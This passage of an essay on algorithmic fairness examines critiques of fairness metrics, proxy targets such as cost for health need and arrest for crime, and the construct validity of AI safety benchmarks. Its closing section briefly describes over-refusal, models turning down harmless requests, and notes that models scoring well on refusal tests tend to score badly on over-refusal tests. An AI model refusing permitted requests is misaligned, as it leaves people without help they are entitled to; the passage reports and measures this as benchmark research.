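In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object that most fairness criteria take the decision-maker's goal as given. The criteria require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired everyone whose productivity exceeded their wage, its hiring would satisfy predictive parity, whatever had caused the differences in productivity. Such criteria also leave out inequality within groups and inequality outside the decision.

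Kasy and Abebe illustrate this with three versions of the COMPAS scores. The first kept the original scores. The second subtracted a point from each black defendant's score and added a point to each white defendant's. The third gave the top score to everyone who reoffended and the bottom score to everyone else. In each version, they treated defendants who scored above 4 as flagged.

| Version of the scores | Share flagged (black / white) | Share of flagged people who reoffended (black / white) | Average days in jail (black / white) | Gap in days |
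|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 49% / 47% | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Original | 59% / 35% | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 52% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Moving from the adjusted scores to perfect prediction achieves predictive parity but almost doubles the racial gap in jail time. The jail times are estimates that assume nothing besides the recorded features affected both a defendant's score and time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The table is also stronger evidence against predictive parity than against metrics in general. Choosing by demographic parity would have led to the adjusted scores, which flagged almost equal shares of each group and produced the smallest gap.

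Kasy and Abebe also want to know who has the power to choose an algorithm's goal. They propose working backwards from its decisions to the value it implicitly places on different people's welfare. Suppose an agency offers training only if

ω × b > c

where b is how much the training would raise a person's income, c is its cost, and ω is the weight the agency gives to that person's gains. The training costs £1,000. If the agency trains someone who would gain £2,000, that person's weight must be above 0.5. If it refuses someone who would gain £5,000, that person's weight must be below 0.2. The agency is acting as if a pound for the first person were worth more than two and a half times a pound for the second. Kasy and Abebe treat these weights as one measure of social power, though an agency could also produce them by misjudging who would benefit. Their alternative to fairness metrics is therefore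 also quantitative.

### Policy without a vote

Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that choosing a measure is a way of governing people. Suppose a company rates the quality of its employees by their average salary over the past three years. Women whom the company has underpaid then count as worse employees, even though the measure may look like a technical shortcut. Staff would probably object if managers announced a policy of promoting whoever already earned most, but few people get to object to a variable in a database.

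Jacobs finds such decisions both in systems and in judgments about them. When a website's designers require users to choose one of two genders, they decide who can have an account. A company also makes a decision when it calls its system "fair" under a narrow definition, and the label can make unequal outcomes look legitimate.

The lack of a vote matters most when a public body makes the choice. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritized utilitarian aims, such as saving the most years of life, over other moral considerations. This major change in medical ethics appears to have happened without much public debate. But critics can at least challenge an explicit formula if they can see it.

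### When a measure becomes a target

People who have a reason to improve a number may do so without improving what it measures. Jacobs quotes the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Under the related Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, such pressure also distorts the activity the number was supposed to monitor. Both laws apply to the teachers who narrowed their lessons to improve their value-added scores.

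The same could happen with a fairness metric. Suppose a bank approves 400 of 1,000 men who apply for loans and 200 of 1,000 women, and a regulator demands equal approval rates. The bank could comply by lending to more women, or by discouraging applications from 500 of the women it would have rejected. In the second case it would approve 200 of 500 women, or 40%, the same rate as for men, without making any more loans. A regulator who also counted loans would notice this, but the bank might then offer women smaller loans.

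The people a system scores can also adapt. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested, and Selbst and colleagues point out that it is easy to imagine a defendant lying.

These laws are rules of thumb that apply most strongly when people know about a measure in advance, gain from a better result and can easily change the number. They are therefore a good argument against relying on one fixed target, but they give little reason to doubt a journalist's analysis of old records that nobody expected to matter.

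### Power in benchmarks and audits

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, make a similar case about the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces" of oppression, and argue that benchmarking involves four of them:

- *Exploitation*: researchers everywhere work to raise the scores, while rich companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
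- *Marginalisation*: researchers who lack computing power, or who work on less widely represented languages, get little recognition.
- *Powerlessness*: skilled researchers compete on terms they did not set, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- *Cultural imperialism*: one group's standards come to look neutral and universal.

One of their examples is Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. Many researchers adopted it as a standard despite its known biases, and with it one particular idea of what toxic language is. Branford and Kraft also describe how companies try to influence results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it released a model whose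 score it advertised. This hid a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

"Oppression" seems too strong a word for the career pressures on AI researchers, and Branford and Kraft expect some readers to dispute it. Their narrower claim that whoever creates a popular benchmark influences what everyone else builds is better supported. They consider the resulting injustice avoidable because the largest companies could change the system. They also accept that science needs some shared standards, and want people with different perspectives to be able to contest them.

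Audits of automated decisions raise the same concern. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn of "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors check the system against technical targets, and the choice returns to the public with the authority of an audit. Their *power test* would add four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
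2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
3. Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors?
4. Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Fraud-detection software could be equally accurate for every group of benefit claimants and save the agency money, while honest claimants whom it flags spend weeks proving their innocence. The software might pass a standard fairness audit, but under the third question those weeks would count as part of its performance. The test has no pass mark, so an agency could answer every question candidly and change nothing. The test's value therefore depends on whether anybody has the authority to act on the answers.

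### Measuring without certifying

One of the best replies comes from researchers who accept much of this criticism. Rediet Abebe, who wrote the critique of fairness metrics with Kasy, also co-wrote *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), which describes four things computing can do for people who want fundamental change. Computing can diagnose a problem by measuring it. It can make people define the problem explicitly. It can serve as a rebuttal by showing what technology cannot achieve. It can also act as a *synecdoche*, a part that stands for the whole, when a dispute about software draws attention to an older injustice. The COMPAS dispute arguably did all four without requiring anyone to certify a system as fair.

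Injustice is also easy to deny when nobody has measured it. A defendant cannot tell from their own score whether the tool that produced it makes more mistakes about black people, and a company can dismiss each complaint as an isolated error. Narayanan cites a 2016 investigation of a disparity that no customer could have discovered from their own address. It found that Amazon's free same-day delivery was available to more than twice as large a share of white people as of black people.

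The critics themselves rely on such figures. Green cites statistical analyses that helped campaigners oppose stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Ragnedda and Ruiu begin with a health-care algorithm for which a better measure of need would have raised black patients' share of extra care places from 17.7% to 46.5%. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. This is inconsistent only if they also hold that no such measurement can be valid.

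Narayanan is among the harshest critics of fairness metrics but wants to keep using them. He argues that even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed. A hiring tool that was no better than a lottery could also pass a bias audit. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, though there is little evidence that their products can identify good employees. One product, Retorio, gave the same video interview a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

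Yet Narayanan thinks fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics and objects only to treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy. Public scrutiny of measured bias has sometimes led to changes. For example, Amazon abandoned a CV screener that was biased by gender, and British police altered a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Some scholars believe such small improvements delay deeper reform, but Narayanan admits this is hard to test.

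Numbers can also support deeper reform. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify anyone who should be detained. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula for setting a detention cut-off, harm this great makes the cut-off very high.

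### The strong claim and the weak claim

The critics' arguments could support the strong claim that no metric of fairness can be valid, or the weak claim that no metric is enough to show that a system is fair.

Selbst and colleagues come close to the strong claim that no metric can capture fairness when they suggest that perhaps no mathematical definition validly describes it. But if fairness is a property of a court and not of its software, that rules out only measures of the software. Researchers could still measure the court, for example by comparing how long it jails people from different groups. Disagreement about what fairness means does not establish the strong claim either, since a metric can be valid for one stated meaning even if other people reject that meaning. Some things are hard to count, such as whether a judge took a defendant's evidence seriously, but this shows only that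 a metric will be incomplete.

A defender of the strong claim could say that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness, as smoke is evidence of fire, but not a measure of it. That position is coherent and fits the earlier doubt about whether fairness can cause a number. But an auditor who accepted it would still collect the same figures and investigate the same systems.

The weak claim is much better supported. The perfect risk tool, the Kentucky judges and the hiring lottery each show that a good score can coexist with a serious problem. A bad score can still justify an investigation, but a good one can't justify approval.

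Narayanan's rule that metrics should never be constraints lies between the two claims. The risk of gaming supports this rule, and so does the argument by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, that popular fairness constraints often make outcomes worse for marginalised groups and can even leave every group worse off. Still, "never" seems too strong. Narayanan himself counts as a partial success the Variance Reduction System, which Facebook built to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements, and such a system would probably need a numerical target. A regulator could also limit a disparity without declaring every system within the limit fair.

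## Is the wrong thing being predicted? Need, risk and merit replaced by proxies

A regulator who limits differences in error rates first has to know what counts as an error, which depends on the *target*, the outcome that developers train a system to predict. Supporters of formal criteria mostly take the target as given and argue about which metric to use. Jacobs and Wallach look for the problem earlier, when developers choose something in the data to represent a construct such as need, risk or merit. If they are right, much of the debate over metrics has been about error rates for the wrong outcome.

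### Health need and health cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used data that outsiders rarely get: one widely used algorithm's scores, inputs and target, together with the patients' medical records. The sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

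Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients were in worse health at the same score.

The problem was the algorithm's target. Its developers had trained it, without race as an input, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and hospitals read the result as a prediction of need. Sicker patients cost more on average, but black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by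 doctors.

The criterion they applied is a form of calibration:

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is an outcome and E is the average. The formula gives opposite verdicts for different choices of Y:

| Outcome (Y) | Score (R) | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
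| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who had only the cost data would have cleared the tool. The Society of Actuaries had judged accuracy by cost prediction when it compared ten leading algorithms, including this one. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose that hospitals spend $1,000 on each condition a white patient has and $800 on each condition a black patient has. A perfectly accurate prediction of $4,000 would then correspond to four conditions for a white patient and five for a black patient.

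### What changed with the target

The best-known result of this research is a simulation in which removing the bias raised the black share of patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped white patients just above the cut-off with black patients just below it whenever the black patient had more chronic conditions, stopping when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on patients' actual conditions, which a real tool would have to predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the original shortfall than as a forecast of what a better tool would achieve.

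Retraining gave a smaller but still large change. The researchers built three algorithms in the same way from the same inputs, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
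| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The black share nearly doubled, while the algorithms differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little indication that the choice of target affected the black share so much.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, without adding a fairness constraint. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores before the change and 7,758 more after it, a reduction of 84%.

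This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the unfairness in this case, at least if fairness means giving places to the sickest patients. A count of conditions is still only a proxy for need. The programme also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care, which may not always be true.

### Audits that share the error

The hospital's records contained a second outcome to check the scores against, but auditors often have only the flawed one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how this can mislead them. The researchers studied software that outlines objects in images, and compared its results with both correct outlines and deliberately corrupted ones. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of face photographs, the performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% measured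 against the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the correct ones. A team that tried to minimise the measured gap could therefore have made the real one worse.

### What "risk" means in a prediction tool

The word "risk" does not specify what might happen or under what conditions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) compares two uses. A judge deciding on pretrial release uses "risk" to mean the chance that a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. A child-welfare hotline worker uses it to mean the chance that a child is in immediate danger, or will suffer long-term neglect, if the agency takes no further action.

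The condition at the end of that definition is a problem because past records show only what happened after the decisions people actually made. Suppose an agency investigated certain families and gave them help that kept their children safe. An algorithm trained on those outcomes will rate similar families as low-risk and recommend against investigating them. Similarly, courts cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have been arrested again, and lenders cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Coston and colleagues cite lending research in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among everyone who applied.

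Coston and colleagues sort such problems by where the data and the task do not match. *Target misalignment* means that the recorded outcome differs from the one people care about, as when cost is recorded in place of need. *Attribute misalignment* means that the inputs have no plausible connection with the outcome, as when researchers claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. *Population misalignment* means that the data describe different people from those the tool will score. They call validity a prerequisite for fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a system respects people's values without knowing what it predicts.

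They suggest that a team check for a bad target by imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. For the hotline, the team might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares the answer it wants with the outcomes in its data. Every family's record shows whether somebody called the hotline about them again, but people report poor families and families of colour more often than other families with the same true risk. Removal of a child from home is a more serious event, but it appears only in cases that the agency investigated.

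One way to defend a proxy is to show that it predicts an outcome the agency doesn't control. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts removal from home, found that its scores also identified children more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is useful evidence, though it is stronger for physical harm than for neglect. The oracle question is less well tested, since Coston and colleagues offer their list of questions only as the outline of a future tool.

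### Arrest in place of crime

Tools that score the "risk of reoffending" usually predict re-arrest. For someone who would commit at most one further offence, leaving aside wrongful arrests, the two are related as follows:

P(re-arrest) = P(new offence) × P(arrest, given the offence)

If an offence were equally likely to lead to arrest whoever committed it, re-arrest would at least rank people in the right order. For drug and traffic offences, ample evidence shows that arrest is more likely for racial minorities. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe.

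Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this assumption with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The share that led to an arrest was:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
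| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Critics of arrest data usually expect gaps in the opposite direction. Much of the difference comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points.

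Fogliato and colleagues offer several explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against black victims, residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, and departments may record crimes differently. The data can't show which matters most. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race, even the direction of the estimate depended on which crimes they included.

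Suppose two defendants, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing another assault. With these arrest rates, their chances of re-arrest are about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A tool that learned from such records could rate the Nashville defendant twice as dangerous. The records would also distort any fairness metric calculated from them. If a tool flagged 100 Memphis defendants who all went on to commit another assault, an auditor would count 26 correct flags and 74 false positives. The rates cited by both sides of the COMPAS dispute also count people who reoffended without being caught as people who did not reoffend.

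The research shows that the error varies with the offence and the place. A developer who assumed that police always arrest black offenders more readily, and lowered every black defendant's score to compensate, could make predictions of violent crime less accurate. The research doesn't establish that risk tools generally favour black defendants, because the data include only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The records also mostly count Hispanic people as white, and the 16 states may not represent the country.

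### How a team settles on a target

Developers rarely choose a poor proxy over a better one after comparing the two. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. It wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

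Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, but they accepted that a good lead brought business to a dealer. The team then defined quality as the chance that a particular dealer would finance the person. Predicting this required data on dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team turned to credit scores, but it had them for only about 10% of leads, mostly as ranges that did not match one another. Market research suggested that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, so the team redefined a good lead as somebody with a score over 500. The models did little better than chance on people near that score. The team looked for more data, decided not to buy an expensive dataset whose usefulness it could not check in advance, and eventually stopped the project.

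The team did not explicitly discuss fairness, and at each step cost and available data mattered more than anyone's views on it. The choice still affected borrowers. Matching people with dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A credit score cut-off of 500 might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked, while shutting out everybody below it. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer.

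Merit is also replaced by proxies. An employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for predicting sales figures. Passi and Barocas explain that a target like this can disadvantage a group because the group has less of the quality, because employers record it less accurately for that group, or because the available data predict it less well. Developers can use performance figures to detect differences in how well the data predict the target, but not to detect inaccurate records if they use the same records to train and test the system.

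### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns part of this concern into a statistical test. Nobody can directly observe whether an applicant would thrive at a law school that has not admitted them. But a school can check whether its algorithm predicts reasonable signs of success better than it predicts something it should not be predicting, such as race. The test has five steps:

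1. Choose one or more *permissible proxies*, such as first-year grades, and an *impermissible proxy*, such as race.
2. Calibrate the algorithm's score separately for each outcome. On data set aside for this purpose, fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of good grades, another that converts it into a probability of being white, and so on.
3. Calculate the *loss* for each person and outcome, which is a penalty for a bad prediction. One common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the prediction comes true and 1.61 if it doesn't.
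4. Compare the losses. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, rank the losses for each person and test whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worst.
5. Return a verdict of "discriminant" or "indiscriminant".

"Discriminant" means there is evidence that the algorithm predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. The test limits the chance of reaching this verdict wrongly, usually to 5%. "Indiscriminant" is inconclusive, because the algorithm may predict the impermissible outcome at least as well or the sample may be too small to tell. Analysts who test several algorithms or several impermissible proxies need to apply a stricter threshold, because running more tests makes at least one false "discriminant" verdict more likely.

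The test allows the algorithm to have a relationship with race, since race may be correlated with real differences in the outcome. It also does not require anyone to choose between error-rate balance and predictive parity. For these reasons, Coston does not regard it as a fairness metric. If an algorithm keeps failing the test, developers should reconsider the target and whether to make the prediction at all, instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

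### Results for law school admissions and COMPAS

Coston trained a model on law school data to predict from undergraduate grades and admission test scores whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The test compared how well the model predicted three permissible proxies (first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam) with how well it predicted gender or race. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

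The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93% of the people in the data were white. A score that contained no information about race could still give everyone a 93% probability of being white, and the loss for each white person would be only 0.07. For an outcome that half of people have, such as above-median grades, an uninformative score has a loss of 0.69. Coston intends the calibration step to remove the effect of different base rates, but it does not remove this advantage. The same thing seems to have happened with family income, where only about 8% of people were in the highest category. The model was barely better than chance at identifying them, yet its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of people.

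A measure that does not depend on base rates gives better evidence of a problem with race. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with an outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 means the score carries no information about the outcome. For the original model, it was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender. The concern about race is therefore justified for that model, but the failure of the model trained to hide race is harder to interpret. A model could also pass wrongly if nearly everyone has the permissible outcome and about half have the impermissible one. One way to correct for this would be to compare each loss with that of an uninformative score.

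For COMPAS, Coston used re-arrest as the permissible proxy, and being under 25 and being black as the impermissible ones. The test did not establish that the scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25. For race, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the scores did not predict re-arrest better than race) was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 for two tests. The scores would have passed if race had been the only test, so the narrow failure on race should not count for much, and neither would a narrow pass.

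Even a clear pass would have been limited evidence that the tool predicts crime well. Re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime, so a tool can predict re-arrest better than race and still predict crime badly. The data also leave out defendants whom courts kept in jail, although the tool is supposed to assess them too. Coston acknowledges both limits and recommends using the test alongside other checks.

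### A better target and the same conflicts

Supporters of formal criteria can accept all this and reply that people must still choose a metric after they choose a better target. The impossibility results hold for any outcome with unequal base rates, including health need. Suppose that 30% of black patients and 20% of white patients have complex needs, and that a tool predicts need directly. In each group, it flags 60% of the patients with complex needs, and 60% of the patients it flags have complex needs. By Chouldechova's identity, it will wrongly flag 17% of black patients without complex needs and 10% of white patients without them. People may mind this imbalance less because a wrong flag brings extra care instead of jail, but the fairness metrics still conflict.

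Finding the bias in the hospital tool took both a measure of health and a suitable metric. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because it suited the way hospitals used the score. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who used demographic parity would have concluded that the tool disadvantaged white patients.

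The choice of target can also affect how severely metrics conflict. The base rates recorded in Broward County are rates of re-arrest. If the two groups' true reoffending rates were closer together than their re-arrest rates, part of the conflict would come from the records, and if they were further apart, the conflict would be worse than it looks. It therefore makes sense to choose the target before the metric, even though choosing the target does not determine which metric to use.

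### Evidence that would separate the two sources

Researchers could estimate how much harm comes from the choice of target and how much from the choice of fairness criterion by varying both on the same data. They would train a system on several plausible targets, apply several fairness criteria to each version, and judge every result by an outcome that none of the versions had used. If changing the target affected that outcome more than changing the criterion did, the target would be the larger source of harm. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends a simpler procedure, in which developers run existing bias tests on several candidate targets before choosing one. Obermeyer and colleagues varied the target but not the criterion in their retraining experiment.

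*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) introduced artificial errors into training data by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones. Unfairness grew with the share of outcomes changed, and the errors had a considerably larger effect than including too few members of the group. This suggests that developers should worry more about wrong labels than about underrepresentation. However, the experiments did not compare a bad target with a badly chosen metric, and the experimenters decided how large the errors would be.

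In health care, test results can supply the independent outcome, but criminal justice has no equivalent. The FBI data do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow one person from a risk score to a later crime that led to no arrest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining police records with victim surveys and with studies that ask people about their own offending, such as one of adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Older defendants or people in other places may behave differently from those adolescents. Until researchers link such self-reports to defendants' risk scores, audits of tools such as COMPAS will measure fairness in predicting arrest, whichever metric they use.

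## Do tests that share a name measure the same thing?

Criminologists have few independent measures of reoffending to check a risk tool against, whereas people who evaluate chatbots have dozens of published tests with labels such as bias, refusal or safety. Test developers have validated few of them, if any. If validation matters as much as Jacobs and Wallach think, tests with the same label should often rank chatbots differently, and some should give rankings closer to those from tests with a different label.

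### Crossing concepts with methods

Two tests can give correlated scores because they use the same method, even if they measure unrelated traits. For example, some people tick "agree" for every item on any questionnaire, which can make their scores for anxiety and ambition correlate. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell (of Campbell's law) and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers measure every concept with every method and put the correlations between all the results in one table.

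Suppose a laboratory measures freedom from bias and skill at reasoning in a set of chatbots. It measures each with a multiple-choice test and with essays that a grader marks. These correlations are invented:

| | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, essays | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, essays | 0.70 | | |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| Reasoning, essays | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

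The two tests of each concept should agree despite their different formats (convergent validity), and here the two pairs correlate at 0.70 and 0.75. Tests of the same concept should also agree with each other more than with tests of the other concept (discriminant validity), and no correlation between a bias test and a reasoning test is above 0.35. Sharing a format should make little difference. Tests of different concepts correlate at 0.30 or 0.35 when they share a format and at 0.10 or 0.15 when they don't, so format has some influence, but much less than concept.

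If the figures for a shared concept and a shared format were reversed, the laboratory's tests would mostly measure how well chatbots answer multiple-choice questions and write essays that graders like.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to language models. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

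Researchers had already raised doubts about such benchmarks. Blodgett and colleagues published an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks in 2021, and Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks in 2025. Desai and colleagues had no validated benchmark to check the others against, so they sorted the benchmarks into groups with similar stated purposes and compared whole groups. The group for safety detection, for example, included one benchmark described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset". The group labels are broad because many designers describe their concepts vaguely, and different labels could have given different results.

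For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the models. Without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders.

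Desai and colleagues first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, which left 48. On four of the eight, including a test of stereotypes, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. The other four accepted a free-text answer only if it matched a reference answer exactly, so a model could fail by phrasing a correct answer differently. They identified these four by comparing their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study. This check was rough because only three models appeared in both studies, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking could lower ρ from 1 to 0.5.

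### Weak agreement among safety tests

Scores on capability benchmarks in the same group mostly agreed, but scores on safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations varied widely within the bias, refusal and safety detection groups, and many were close to zero or negative. If two bias tests correlate negatively, models that look less biased on one tend to look more biased on the other.

Rankings use only a model's total score, so Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions. They used *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

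P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above that difficulty has a 73% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers held back 20% of the answers and predicted whether they were correct in two ways. The first gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. The researchers scored accuracy by how often a correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one.

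| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gain for safety tests is more than twice that for capability tests, but it is small on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, which is probably false for some of them. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

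The last row is a useful check on the method because researchers already knew that the concepts differed. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Designers created tests for it because a model that refuses everything can do well on a test of refusing harmful requests. Models that did well on one type of test tended to do badly on the other. If both types had been called "safety" tests, this would have looked like a failure of measurement.

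Agreement among capability tests does not prove that they are valid either. Reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as closely as with one another, and only summarisation was clearly distinct. A general ability that helps with almost every task could explain this, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove its influence. The same ability could also help explain why rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability tests than to one another.

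### What a bias test may measure instead

BBQ is a widely used set of questions about social bias. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

To find out whether a benchmark belonged in a different group, Desai and colleagues compared how strongly it correlated with each, ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative:

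difference = average |ρ| with the other group − average |ρ| with its own group

The difference for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, easily passed the same check, with differences between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three capabilities tested.

Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge tests by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). Models must use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and they are scored on how far their predictions depart from demographic parity. A model whose predictions reflect real income inequalities more accurately may therefore get a worse score. Whether that is a fault depends on whether fairness requires parity, which is an old dispute. Anyone who thinks fair predictions are accurate ones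 would object to the scoring rule itself.

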